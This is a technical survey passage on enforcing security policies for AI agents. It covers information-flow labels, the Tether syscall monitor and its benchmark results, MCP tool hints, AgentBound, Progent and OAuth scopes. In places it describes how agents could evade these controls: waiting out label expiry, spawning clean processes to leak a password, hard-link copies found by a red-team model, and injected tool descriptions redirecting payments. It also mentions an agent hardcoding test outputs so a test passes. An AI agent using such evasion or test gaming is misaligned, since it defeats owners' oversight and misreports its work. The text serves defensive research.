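Labels that never clear will eventually reach files that have nothing to do with the secret. In the example project, a test reads `.env` and saves its results in `cache/`. The next build reads `cache/` and acquires the label, so it can no longer download packages. The kernel cannot distinguish this from the sequence in the table of *P* and *Q*, because a read of `.env`, a write to the cache, a read of the cache and a connection look the same whether the cached file contains a password or a list of passing tests.

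The rules make this worse by treating access as influence. ContractWarden labels a file when a labelled process opens it for writing, even if the process writes nothing secret or nothing at all. If a test reads `.env` and then opens `run.log` to add a line, ContractWarden labels the whole log, and every program that reads the log afterwards loses network access.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as label creep, in a simulation without language models. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divided the calls among several agents, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data was labelled from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that ran with a label or introduced one.

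Some of this loss comes from the task itself, because a step that needs sensitive data has to carry the label. The rest comes from passing data through agents that don't need it. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points of loss compared with direct connections. The added loss grew as tasks got longer. No arrangement eliminated the loss, but keeping the sensitive calls together in a few agents reduced the total. Using more agents also reduced it, but can mean many more connections to monitor.

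Their measure overstates the practical harm in one respect, because a labelled call isn't necessarily blocked. A process that has lost the network can still compile code, for example. But the result supports running the tests in separate processes that write to a separate directory, which the download step never reads. Then the label blocks a download only if data has crossed a boundary that the owner meant to keep.

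Tracking data more precisely would also help. Inside an agent, a cautious system gives each tool call the labels of everything the model has read, even if most of it didn't influence the call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs did. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. An owner who worries about accidents may accept that rate, but an attacker who can retry will look for the misses. A kernel monitor can't use this method because it can't see inside the model or any other program.

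AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread by giving each new prompt a fresh label and letting users set labels to expire. That works for a monitor that only records events, although Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often AgentLoupe labels too much or too little. In a sandbox that blocks operations, an agent could wait for the label to expire and then connect.

ActPlane's suggested remedy, starting a fresh subprocess, raises a similar question. Zheng and colleagues write that this clears inherited labels, but they also list creating a process among the events that spread labels. They don't explain how the kernel decides whether a new process inherits labels or starts without them. If an agent could start a clean process itself, it could pass the password as an argument and evade the rule. They don't test the remedy in their experiments. None of the rules in their data set removes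 a label, which they attribute to the lack of long sessions.

The remaining problem is how to remove labels deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information, from endorsement, which lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists sound rules for relaxing labels among the field's unsolved problems. Cui and colleagues say that ContractWarden also needs a mechanism for removing labels, and that ordinary task code must never be able to clear a label just by declaring its data safe.

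A trusted program or person outside the kernel has to judge whether the cached file contains only test results. The kernel can carry out a release, but it can't make this decision because it has no information about the purpose of an operation. For the same reason, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, doesn't let vendors claim compliance on the basis of a kernel monitor alone.

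Two recent designs try to keep such decisions narrow. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a release works once, for one program, one destination and one exact piece of data, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless file and then send a different one. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), asks the data's owner only when its rules can't settle a case. Its content checker returns only `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`, because an explanation could reveal part of the protected data. ActPlane's results, however, depend on giving the agent a reason, so a sandbox that guards secrets needs explanations written in advance, based on the rule rather than the file's contents.

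## The case for inferring copies and uploads from system calls

ContractWarden labels every process that has read a protected file, and then every file that the process opens for writing. It doesn't try to work out what the process did with the data. Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, runs each command on a trial basis and uses its system calls to infer whether it copied, combined, uploaded or deleted files. It then decides whether to keep the results. Tether distinguishes eleven actions, fewer than Landlock's 17 rights, but several describe data moving from one place to another, which a permission on a single file can't express.

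### Eleven actions for where data went

Tether keeps a label for every file and network host, and for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, the secrecy labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. Tether also records whether the agent has administrator rights.

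| Action | What happened | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | Data from or about a file reached the agent | The context gains the file's label |
| `recvNet` | A network reply reached the agent | The context gains the host's label |
| `write` | The agent put data of its own into a file | The file gains the context's label |
| `create` | A new file or directory appeared | Its contents start with the context's label |
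| `delete` | A file or directory disappeared | Its label is reset |
| `copy` | One file's data went into another file | The destination takes the source's label |
| `concatenate` | Several files' data went into one file | The destination takes the strictest of their labels |
| `downloadNet` | A network reply went into a file | The file takes the host's label |
| `sendNet` | The agent sent data of its own to a host | None |
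| `uploadNet` | A file's data went to a host | None |
| `escalatePrivilege` | The agent switched to administrator rights, for example with `sudo` | The privilege level changes |

The value of `copy` is easiest to see by leaving it out. Write *T* for the context's label, σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, and ⊔ for the operation that picks the stricter of two labels. If `cp` copies a sensitive file *s* to *d*, and the vocabulary has only `read` and `write`, the labels change in two steps:

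- `read`: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*s*)
- `write`: σ(*d*) becomes σ(*d*) ⊔ *T*

The label on *d* is right, but the context is now Sensitive too, although the model never received the file's contents. Every file the agent writes afterwards will inherit that label. With `copy`, σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) combined with a label for *d*'s folder, and *T* stays the same.

A `copy` can also lower a label. If the agent later copies a public template over *d*, the sensitive contents are gone and *d* becomes public again. Under ContractWarden, *d* would keep its sensitive label, because labels only accumulate.

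`uploadNet` similarly improves on `sendNet` by naming the file the data came from, so a rule can check that file's label.

### From a proposed command to a committed change

The part of Tether that runs commands and infers actions is called Isolate. It handles each command as follows:

1. It starts the command in a disposable file layer, which stores all changes separately from the real files.
2. It records the system calls of the command and its child processes with `strace`, and sends their network traffic through a local proxy.
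3. When the command makes a network request, the proxy holds it. Isolate infers the actions so far, and the policy decides whether the request may go out.
4. When the command ends, the policy checks the complete list of actions.
5. If the policy permits all of them, Isolate applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The file layer builds on the tool `try`, which *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Like Sandlock, `try` uses copy-on-write storage, in this case from the Linux filesystem OverlayFS. In the directory that holds the changes, a deletion appears as a marker that hides the original file. To apply the changes, `try` moves the changed files into place and deletes whatever the markers hide.

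The layer alone isn't enough to tell what a command did. When a program renames a file, `try` reports one deletion and one creation without connecting them. Tether needs the system calls to establish that the new file contains the old one's data.

It needs the proxy because a file layer has no effect on the network. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that shows programmers the effects of a shell script as they write it, uses the same kind of layer and doesn't contain network requests. Tether decides on each request while the command is running, so a package manager doesn't have to wait until the end for a reply. This means a command isn't entirely reversible. If it makes a permitted request and then a forbidden change to a file, Isolate can discard the change but can't undo the request.

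An automatic policy also makes reversible changes more practical, because nobody has to review them. In the staged filesystem of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), only the user can commit a session's changes. That gives the user control but requires their attention, whereas Tether can check every command automatically.

Tether needs its file layer to withstand more than `try` was designed for. Lamprou and colleagues built `try` to guard against mistakes and accidents, and they exclude programs that know about it and actively try to get around it. In Tether, Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may control every command the agent proposes. They handle this difference by assuming that the file layer, the tracer and the proxy can be trusted, and they treat sandbox escapes as out of scope.

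### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues explain Tether with the example of a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`, labeled Sensitive. The agent may use the file locally but must not send its contents to `api.github.com`, though it may upload a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to the same site. A simplified policy has one rule, which permits `uploadNet` only if the source file is Public.

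| Step | Action that Tether infers | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(scratch/report.txt, api.github.com)` | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(data/servers.csv, scratch/report.txt)` | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report again | `uploadNet(scratch/report.txt, api.github.com)` | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command's text, or a fixed list of permitted paths and hosts, must treat them alike. For example, OpenShell would allow all three steps under a policy that gives `curl` access to the site.

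The rule also works if the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, because each copy passes the label on. This is harder for a system that keeps a list of past events instead of labels, such as Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each condition in a Dogwood rule matches an earlier event of the session within a set time window. A rule can block the upload of a file that an earlier event copied from the inventory, but chains of two and three copies each need another rule. If *m* different actions can copy data, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. With three such actions and chains of up to four copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns.

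A broad Dogwood rule could block uploads of anything written after a command had read the inventory. It would catch chains of any length, but it would also block the upload of a new report copied from a public template. Tether allows that upload because the template is labeled Public.

The simplified rule leaves out the agent's context. If the model has read the inventory, it can include that information in a later command, and the file labels don't track this. The full policy therefore checks the stricter of the context's label and the file's label before each upload.

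This weakens the example somewhat. The owner wanted the agent to use the inventory for local checks and still upload harmless reports. Under the full policy, the agent can do both only if it uploads the reports first. Once the inventory's contents have reached the model, Tether blocks every upload to the site, even if the file is a public template.

### How many files a process read before it wrote

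When a process writes to a file, Isolate chooses the action by counting the files that the process has read:

- If it has read none, the action is `write`, since the data must have come from the command itself and so from the agent.
- If it has read one, the action is `copy`.
- If it has read several, the action is `concatenate`.

The count includes files whose contents reached the process indirectly, for example through a pipe from another program. If a program adds to a file without emptying it first, Isolate also counts that file as a source, because its old contents remain. When a process writes to the terminal, Isolate infers a `read` of every file counted for that process, because the output goes to the model. Isolate ignores the standard system files that programs load when they start, as long as nothing has modified them.

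If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date to `b.txt`, Isolate wrongly infers a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`. To avoid this error, it would have to determine whether the output depended on the input. Comparing the two files isn't enough, because a program can summarise or encode what it reads. The output depends on the input if the script would have written something different had `a.txt` been different, but Tether observes only one run. Sistla and colleagues point out that no method can reconstruct the flow of data exactly from system calls in every case.

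Tether therefore has to err in one direction, and it assumes that everything a process has read may be in everything it writes afterwards, because the opposite error could make a sensitive file look harmless. In the example, this assumption makes a harmless file look sensitive, and the sandbox may refuse one of the agent's commands as a result.

### When a search reads every file

The rule causes the most trouble with `grep -r`, which searches a folder and its subfolders for a piece of text. `grep` has to open and read each file to search it. If one of the files is secret, the system calls show that the process read it and then wrote to the terminal, whether the output contains a password or only a line from a README. Tether treats the output as secret and refuses the command or later ones. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

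Strictly speaking, Tether is partly right. If `grep` finds no match in the secret file, the agent learns that the text isn't in it. That information is useless for most searches, but a monitor can't distinguish those searches from the others.

`try` could avoid many of these cases by hiding chosen paths from a command. It places deletion markers in the layer, so the command runs as if the files didn't exist. A recursive search that can't open the secret file doesn't acquire its label. Lamprou and colleagues hid the system's list of user accounts from scripts in five software repositories, and the repositories' intended changes still went through correctly. This is in effect the old path rule applied one command at a time, and it helps only when the command doesn't need the file.

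Researchers who track data through language models face a similar problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an approach that estimates which messages influenced a response and then regenerates it from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less strict label because the model produced it without the sensitive input. A disposable file layer would similarly allow a second run of the search without the secret file, and the agent could receive that run's output. Tether doesn't do this, and doing so would double the running time of the affected commands.

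*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's log for content that reappears in an output, perhaps reworded, and for content that only affected which action the agent chose. It needs the complete log, so it can help an investigator afterwards but can't block an upload.

### The project folder with eleven actions

Tether's mapping lets `sed -i` save `main.py` without permission to delete it, while Landlock and SELinux both require that permission. `sed -i` finishes by renaming a temporary file to `main.py`, and Tether translates this into a `copy` from the temporary file to `main.py` and a `delete` of the temporary file. The owner could forbid `delete` on `src/*.py` and `sed -i` would still work, because its temporary file's name doesn't end in `.py`. Deleting `main.py` or moving it away would violate the rule.

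The mapping only partly protects `run.log`. Adding a line counts as `concatenate`, emptying the log counts as `write`, and replacing it with another file counts as `copy`, so the owner could allow `concatenate` and block the other two. But overwriting part of the log without emptying it also counts as `concatenate`, so an agent could still alter earlier results.

The rule for `.env` remains awkward. The tests read the file and print their results, so Isolate infers that the model has read `.env`, even if they print only the number that passed. If the owner labels `.env` Secret, the tested policy blocks the tests. If the label is Sensitive, the tests run, but the policy then blocks sending anything to outside hosts, so the next build can't download its packages.

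The agent's context can't return to a lower label because Sistla and colleagues left out an action for deliberate release, which their policy didn't need. They say it would be easy to add, and a project like this one seems to need it.

Tether can't express the last rule the owner wanted, which allows a commit only after the tests have passed. None of its eleven actions describes starting an ordinary program, and its state can't record a test result. ActPlane and Tether both have memory, but only ActPlane can express this rule.

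### Testing the mapping

If Isolate misses one way of copying a file, a sensitive file can keep a Public label, and every later decision about it may be wrong. Linux has many ways to copy files, including ordinary tools, chains of programs and system calls that move data inside the kernel.

Sistla and colleagues check the mapping with generated workflows. A generator draws up a plan, such as putting inventory data in a temporary file, combining it with another input, writing the result to the report and trying to upload the report. The test first translates the plan directly into abstract actions and gives them to the policy. It then picks a real mechanism at random for each step, runs the resulting shell script in Isolate and gives the policy the actions that Isolate infers. Both versions should produce the same decision and final labels, so a difference points to a mistake in the mapping.

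This is a better test than a list of example commands because it covers sequences nobody thought to write down. But the generator can only use mechanisms its developers know about, and those are also the ones they are most likely to have handled in Isolate.

Tether's developers therefore also told a language model to get past the monitor, in ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the developers fixed the gaps it found. One gap in an early version involved hard links, which are additional names for a file, created with `link`. The final 0% applies to ten small tasks, and a second model removed any command that it judged to be outside Tether's scope.

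### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. An owner can describe a bad state and ask for a proof that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to it. A language model tries to write the proof, and Lean checks every step, so the owner doesn't have to trust the model. If such a sequence exists, the model can search for it.

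Sistla and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the context never becomes Secret if it didn't start that way. Only `read` and `recvNet` can change the context's label *T*, and the policy refuses both when the source is Secret. A permitted action can therefore combine *T* only with labels up to Sensitive. Combining two labels gives the stricter one, so if *T* is no higher than Sensitive before an action, it is no higher than Sensitive afterwards. By induction, the same holds after any number of actions.

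The other six properties concern outgoing data, permitted and forbidden hosts, protected system files and administrator rights. The full policy has 24 rules and many exceptions for particular paths, so an owner can judge seven short statements much more easily than the policy.

Sistla and colleagues also proved that, for every policy in the language, changing the order of the rules never changes a decision, a refused action leaves the labels as they were, and no added rule can override an existing prohibition. The last property matters when several people maintain a policy, because none of them can accidentally cancel another's prohibition by permitting something.

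These proofs all start from the abstract actions. They don't show that Isolate infers the right actions, that the proxy catches every request or that the kernel works correctly. The theorem about secret data also depends on the labels the owner assigns at the start. If the owner labels `.env` Public, the theorem still holds when the agent uploads the passwords in it. The proofs also don't show that a policy is useful, since a policy that refuses everything would satisfy all seven properties.

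### Results on recorded runs

To test Tether, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software tasks in ten environments that imitate production systems. The agent worked only on its main task in benign runs and also pursued a harmful side task in adversarial runs. All runs used the same rules, but the labels and permitted hosts were set for each task from the description of the main task.

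Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They used an open-source version of Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| | Tether | Auto Mode, default | Auto Mode with Tether's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: adversarial runs blocked, of 199 | 199 | 173 | 164 |
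| MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked, of 218 | 5 | 77 | 32 |
| LinuxArena: adversarial runs blocked, of 145 | 145 | 142 | 143 |
| LinuxArena: benign runs blocked, of 1,372 | 69 | 78 | 23 |

Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 benign ones, or 4.7%. Auto Mode with the policy wrongly blocked 3.5% of the benign runs but missed 37 of the adversarial ones. Its verdicts could also change when it reviewed the same run again, and it didn't detect attacks inside scripts.

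Tether's advantage over Auto Mode is uneven. Of the 37 adversarial runs that Auto Mode missed when given the policy, 35 come from MonitoringBenchHonest, which has only four different side tasks. On LinuxArena, which has 81 side tasks, Auto Mode missed two adversarial runs and wrongly blocked one-third as many benign runs as Tether did. A developer who mainly worries about interruptions could reasonably prefer Auto Mode for tasks like those in LinuxArena.

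The 74 mistaken refusals have three causes:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, which the task hadn't asked for | 50 |
| The agent contacted a host that the task hadn't declared | 7 |
| A command such as `grep -r` read files marked Sensitive or Secret | 17 |

Sistla and colleagues consider the refusals in the first two groups correct because the policy forbade those actions, and they suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. But some of the edits were part of installing a package, and a user whose installation fails may disagree. Only the 17 refusals in the last group, about 1% of the benign runs, came from the difficulty of inferring actions. For this policy at least, the choice of what to protect caused more refusals than that difficulty did.

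Even if Tether blocks only 4.7% of harmless runs, nearly all the runs it blocks may be harmless, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 is malicious, Tether would block that run and about 46 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the blocked runs would be attacks. Sistla and colleagues raise this problem. The rate may also be somewhat higher than 4.7% on new tasks, because they refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks.

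The perfect score on adversarial runs also doesn't establish that the miss rate is zero. Even if the 344 runs were independent samples, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.9% at the 95% confidence level. They aren't independent, since 199 of them share four side tasks. The recorded agents also couldn't adapt to Tether, because they had finished before the replay began.

### Runs outside Tether's scope

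The 344 runs are those in which Isolate could trace every action and translate it into one of the eleven. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that depended on services they couldn't imitate, as well as runs with background processes or databases. Isolate's tracing stops when the main command ends, so it can't follow a program that continues in the background. It can trace a program's connection to a database, but not which records the program read or changed.

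A stricter policy can refuse all background processes and all contact with databases. According to Sistla and colleagues, this would intercept another 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of those in LinuxArena. These figures are weak evidence for the policy because it also stops harmless uses, and they give no rate of mistaken refusals. Many software projects can't run their tests without a database. Tether also blocks shared memory and `io_uring`, which programs can use to move data without the usual calls. So far, it can read encrypted web traffic only for the imitation services in the evaluation.

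No monitor of this kind can assess a further 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena, because judging the agent's behaviour in them requires reading the content it produced. If these figures are shares of all the runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay, only about 36% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 6% of the LinuxArena runs were within Tether's scope.

The owner's failing test is a small example of how an agent can do harm that system calls don't reveal. The agent can correct the error in `main.py`, or it can insert a line that makes the program return whatever the test expects. Both edits write to a file that the agent may edit, so Tether infers the same actions with the same labels. Even eleven hundred actions defined by system calls wouldn't distinguish the two edits, because they differ in what the code means.

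Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model that labels each such change with an abstract action. A rule could then refuse an edit that weakens a security check, for example, and Lean could still prove properties of the policy. The guarantee would depend on the model classifying such edits correctly.

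## Coarse actions applied to tools rather than files

System calls reveal as little about mail, payment services and code-hosting sites as about the database records that Tether can't trace. Agents usually reach these services through tools, which here means functions that the harness offers the model, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. Suppose the owner of the example project also lets the agent work on GitHub, which stores the project's code and the discussion of changes to it. The rules then have to cover comments and merges as well as files.

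### What the four actions mean without a file

| Service | Read | Write | Execute | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail account | Search and open messages | Save a draft, send a message | Start a rule that forwards mail | Delete a message |
| Code host | View code and issues | Comment, upload code, merge a change | Start an automated build | Delete a branch |
| Database | `SELECT` | `INSERT`, `UPDATE` | Call a stored procedure | `DELETE`, `DROP TABLE` |
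| Browser | Open a page | Submit a form | Run a script in the page | Press a "Delete" button |

Read, write, execute and remove can also describe actions on tools, but each then covers operations that differ more from one another than file operations do. Writing to a mail account includes saving a draft, which only the owner sees, and sending a message, which the sender can't reliably recall. Reading isn't always safe, because opening a web page sends its address to the site, and the address can contain a password. In a browser, the model may have only a general tool such as `click`, which takes a screen position. Whether the click opens a page, buys something or deletes something depends on the page.

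Companies use such vocabularies. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes a product that connects agents to business software, in which each operation is labelled `read`, `write`, `delete`, `search` or `execute`. Amazon Web Services sorts every operation on its platform into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes, but has no class for removal.

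### Why the mapping starts from names and arguments

When the agent merges a change on GitHub, a process on its machine opens an encrypted connection and sends data. An LSM hook receives the address and the amount of data, and it receives the same kind of information when the agent posts a comment.

GitHub's API uses `POST` for comments, `PUT` for merges and `DELETE` for branch deletions, so a proxy that decrypts the traffic could separate them with rules on methods and paths, like OpenShell's. But the agent may reach GitHub through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A remote MCP server receives every tool call as a `POST` to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments inside the message.

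Pirch et al. conclude that agents need application-level filtering as well as network filtering, because a coworker and an attacker may both have accounts on the same messaging service.

The mapping therefore has to start from the tool's name and arguments. The tool's author or the harness can supply the mapping, or the service can build it into its access tokens, which programs present to act on an account.

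Tool names are a weaker basis for access rules than system calls, because the kernel defines what each system call does and ordinary programs can't change it. An agent can acquire new tools while it works, and Pirch and colleagues describe how a malicious extension could replace a helper program that a trusted tool relies on. A rule for `read_calendar` would then apply to whatever code now runs under that name. They recommend a fixed list of tools, a record of where each one came from, and checks on the tools' arguments.

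### What tool authors declare

IronClaw is one of the four general-purpose agents examined by Pirch and colleagues, who call its tool permissions coarse-grained. It runs tools in a sandbox with four permissions: reading files in the workspace, making web requests, calling other tools and using secrets. A tool has none of these by default, and a comment in IronClaw's source code describes the set as "intentionally minimal".

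Parameters make the permissions more precise. A tool's author lists hosts, paths and request methods in a capabilities file, much as a Landlock rule pairs a right with a path. The secrets permission resembles Visible in ClawLess. A tool can check whether a key exists, but only the software around the sandbox inserts the key's value into a request.

A sample file in IronClaw's documentation limits a tool to `POST` requests on one host and read-only access to the workspace, but another entry lets it call `shell`. If that shell is unrestricted, the other limits do little to constrain the tool. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server.

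MCP has its own vocabulary for tool authors, which consists of four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | What it says when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True |

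Because these defaults describe the worst case, a hint can only make a strict harness more lenient. The dangerous error is therefore a harmless label on a destructive tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, warns that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. Under the specification, harnesses must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the maintainers recommend sandboxing or network controls wherever the owner needs a guarantee.

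Even if every hint were accurate, many tools have none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from the remote servers they could reach in the official registry. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints for each. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools are marked as destructive.

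Few harnesses act on the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default path of a tool call through the source code of 41 open-source applications and development kits. Thirty-two had no approval step. In 39 of the 41, a destructive hint changed nothing. Only OpenAI's Codex used the hints to decide whether to ask the user.

They also calculated what would happen if every harness asked for approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. The share of combinations of harness and destructive tool with no approval step would fall from 74.9% to 5.4%, but there would be many more approval requests. These two figures cover only tools that their search rules had flagged as possibly destructive. Including the destructive tools that the search missed raises the remaining share to at least 10.6%. All three figures assume that servers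 are honest.

According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP interest group has not settled whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer, extensible set. When someone proposes a new hint, the maintainers ask what a harness would do differently if it had that hint, which is similar to the test for adding a file action.

### AgentBound: from a declaration to a container

An operating system can enforce some declarations about tools. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) give each MCP server a manifest, a file that lists which of 18 capabilities the server needs. They derived these capabilities by matching published uses of agents to Android's app permissions, then removing or merging permissions that make little sense on a desktop computer. The capabilities include reading, writing and deleting files, running commands, and outgoing network access.

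When the server starts, the user fills in the specific folders and hosts it may access, and AgentBound runs it in a Docker container limited to those. AgentBound's permission vocabulary separates writing from deleting, but the container attaches each folder as either read-only or read-write, so an owner who grants writing and withholds deletion gets no protection from deletion. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that an enforcement engine may treat writing and deletion as a single permission.

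Language models can write most of the manifest. For 48 popular servers, the generated manifests matched manual reviews by two of the researchers on 787 of 816 decisions. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a server from working rather than give it too much access. The researchers also asked the developers of 96 servers for their opinion, and the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 who accepted or rejected a manifest.

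In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked a Google Maps tool that contacted an attacker's machine instead of Google. It didn't block an attack in which a clock tool's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. The request still went to a permitted host, and only the recipient changed. Hostile commands injected into a database query also got through, because the server needed the database for its normal work.

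### Rules on arguments

*Progent* (2025) checks each tool call's arguments, so it can make the distinction that AgentBound misses. A language model can set restrictions on each tool based on the user's request and propose updates after a tool returns a result. The user can also write the rules. For example, a rule could allow `transfer` only to the landlord's account and only for amounts up to €1,000.

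This removes the limit of a short action list, but someone has to write a correct condition for every argument that matters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on those policies, and that a hostile tool result could lead the update step to relax a restriction. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent narrows a policy automatically but expands it only with approval. This reduces the danger if the person approving reads the change.

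A correct condition on a single call can still fail if the agent can change the data that the condition relies on. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which planted messages lead an agent to change the user's emergency contact, then pay a deposit to that contact. A rule that allows payments to saved contacts would permit the payment. The owner would also have to restrict the agent's ability to edit the contact list, or check payments against a list that the agent can't change.

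### One token for a comment, a merge and a deletion

OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, lets an application act on an account without the user's password. Each token has scopes, which are permissions that the service checks on every request. On GitHub, an older "classic" token with the `repo` scope covers every repository the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools on GitHub's MCP server that an agent can use with this token, including 16 that can write.

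Suppose the owner wants the agent to comment on a proposed change to the example project. The agent shouldn't merge the change into the main version or delete the branch that contains it. Assuming the owner's account can do all three, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Comment | Merge | Delete the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to connect to GitHub | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
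| Classic token with `repo` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-grained token | Needs write on issues or pull requests | Needs write on contents | Needs write on contents |
| MCP hints | Not read-only | Not read-only, perhaps destructive | Not read-only, destructive |
| Rules on tool names and arguments | Can name the discussion | Can name the change | Can name the branch |

The classic token makes neither distinction. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens separate the comment from the other two operations and can cover a single repository, so they suit this owner. However, they can't let an agent merge changes without also letting it delete branches, because both operations need write permission on the repository's contents.

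GitHub's branch protection can fill part of that gap by letting an owner require a review before a merge or forbid deleting a particular branch. Like the append-only mark on `run.log`, this restriction is attached to the object rather than the agent.

Even the comment can do harm. If the agent has read `.env`, it can post a password in the discussion, and GitHub may email the comment to everyone who follows the project.

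An operation can also have no single smallest scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes that Google publishes for 517 of its programming interfaces. When an operation lists several scopes, any one is enough, and the developer chooses. If one scope contains another, the developer can choose the smaller one. But one scope might allow reading every file, while another allows reading and changing only the files an application created. Neither contains the other, so the owner has to decide which extra access matters less.

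### Recipient, amount, reversibility and authority

Finer scopes still describe kinds of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers an operator, such as starting a transfer, but not its operands, such as the recipient and the amount. The bank therefore treats a rent payment and a payment to a thief as equally valid uses of the same token.

Tokens can carry more detail. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for structured details. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which authorises the specific operations and arguments that the user's task implies. In its developers' tests, PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call, but the tests don't show how often it would misread a real user's request.

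Amounts also add up across calls. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking would pass a €1,500 limit, but together they exceed it. The check needs a running total, which neither a token scope nor a hint provides.

Whether a call is reversible can depend on its arguments. In the same example, the agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user still loses €900. The same tool might book a refundable ticket if given a different fare code. None of the four MCP hints indicates whether a call is reversible or which other call would reverse it. `idempotentHint` can be true for a permanent deletion, because deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once.

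A tool call also doesn't show whose authority it uses. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) finds that some MCP servers never check authorisation, and many check it only once and store the result for the server and the resource. If the owner signs in to approve one merge, another agent that can reach the same server may later merge changes with the owner's rights. A Linux kernel check at least receives the calling process and the user it runs as, but an MCP server has to identify the caller itself because the platform has no common permission system.

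### The same action under two different tasks

All of these schemes can be correct about an action and still give the wrong answer for the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. In its main example, a Skill analyses a code repository, collects information about the machine and sends a report to an outside server. If the user asks for the machine's details and wants the report sent, all three actions belong to the task. If the user asks only for a local summary of recent changes, collecting the details and sending the report are excessive.

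The actions are the same in both cases, so a fixed set *G* must allow them in both or in neither. Wu and colleagues therefore define over-privilege relative to the user's request *p*. A sensitive action *a* is over-privileged if *p* doesn't authorise it, or if the Skill can complete *p* without it.

SkillScope tests the definition in four stages:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in the Skill's instructions and code, and marks those that don't fit the Skill's stated purpose.
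2. It generates user requests from paths through the graph.
3. For each request, it assesses whether the user authorised the marked action, then runs the Skill again without it and checks whether the task still succeeds.
4. It rewrites the Skill so that a confirmed action runs only when the task calls for it.

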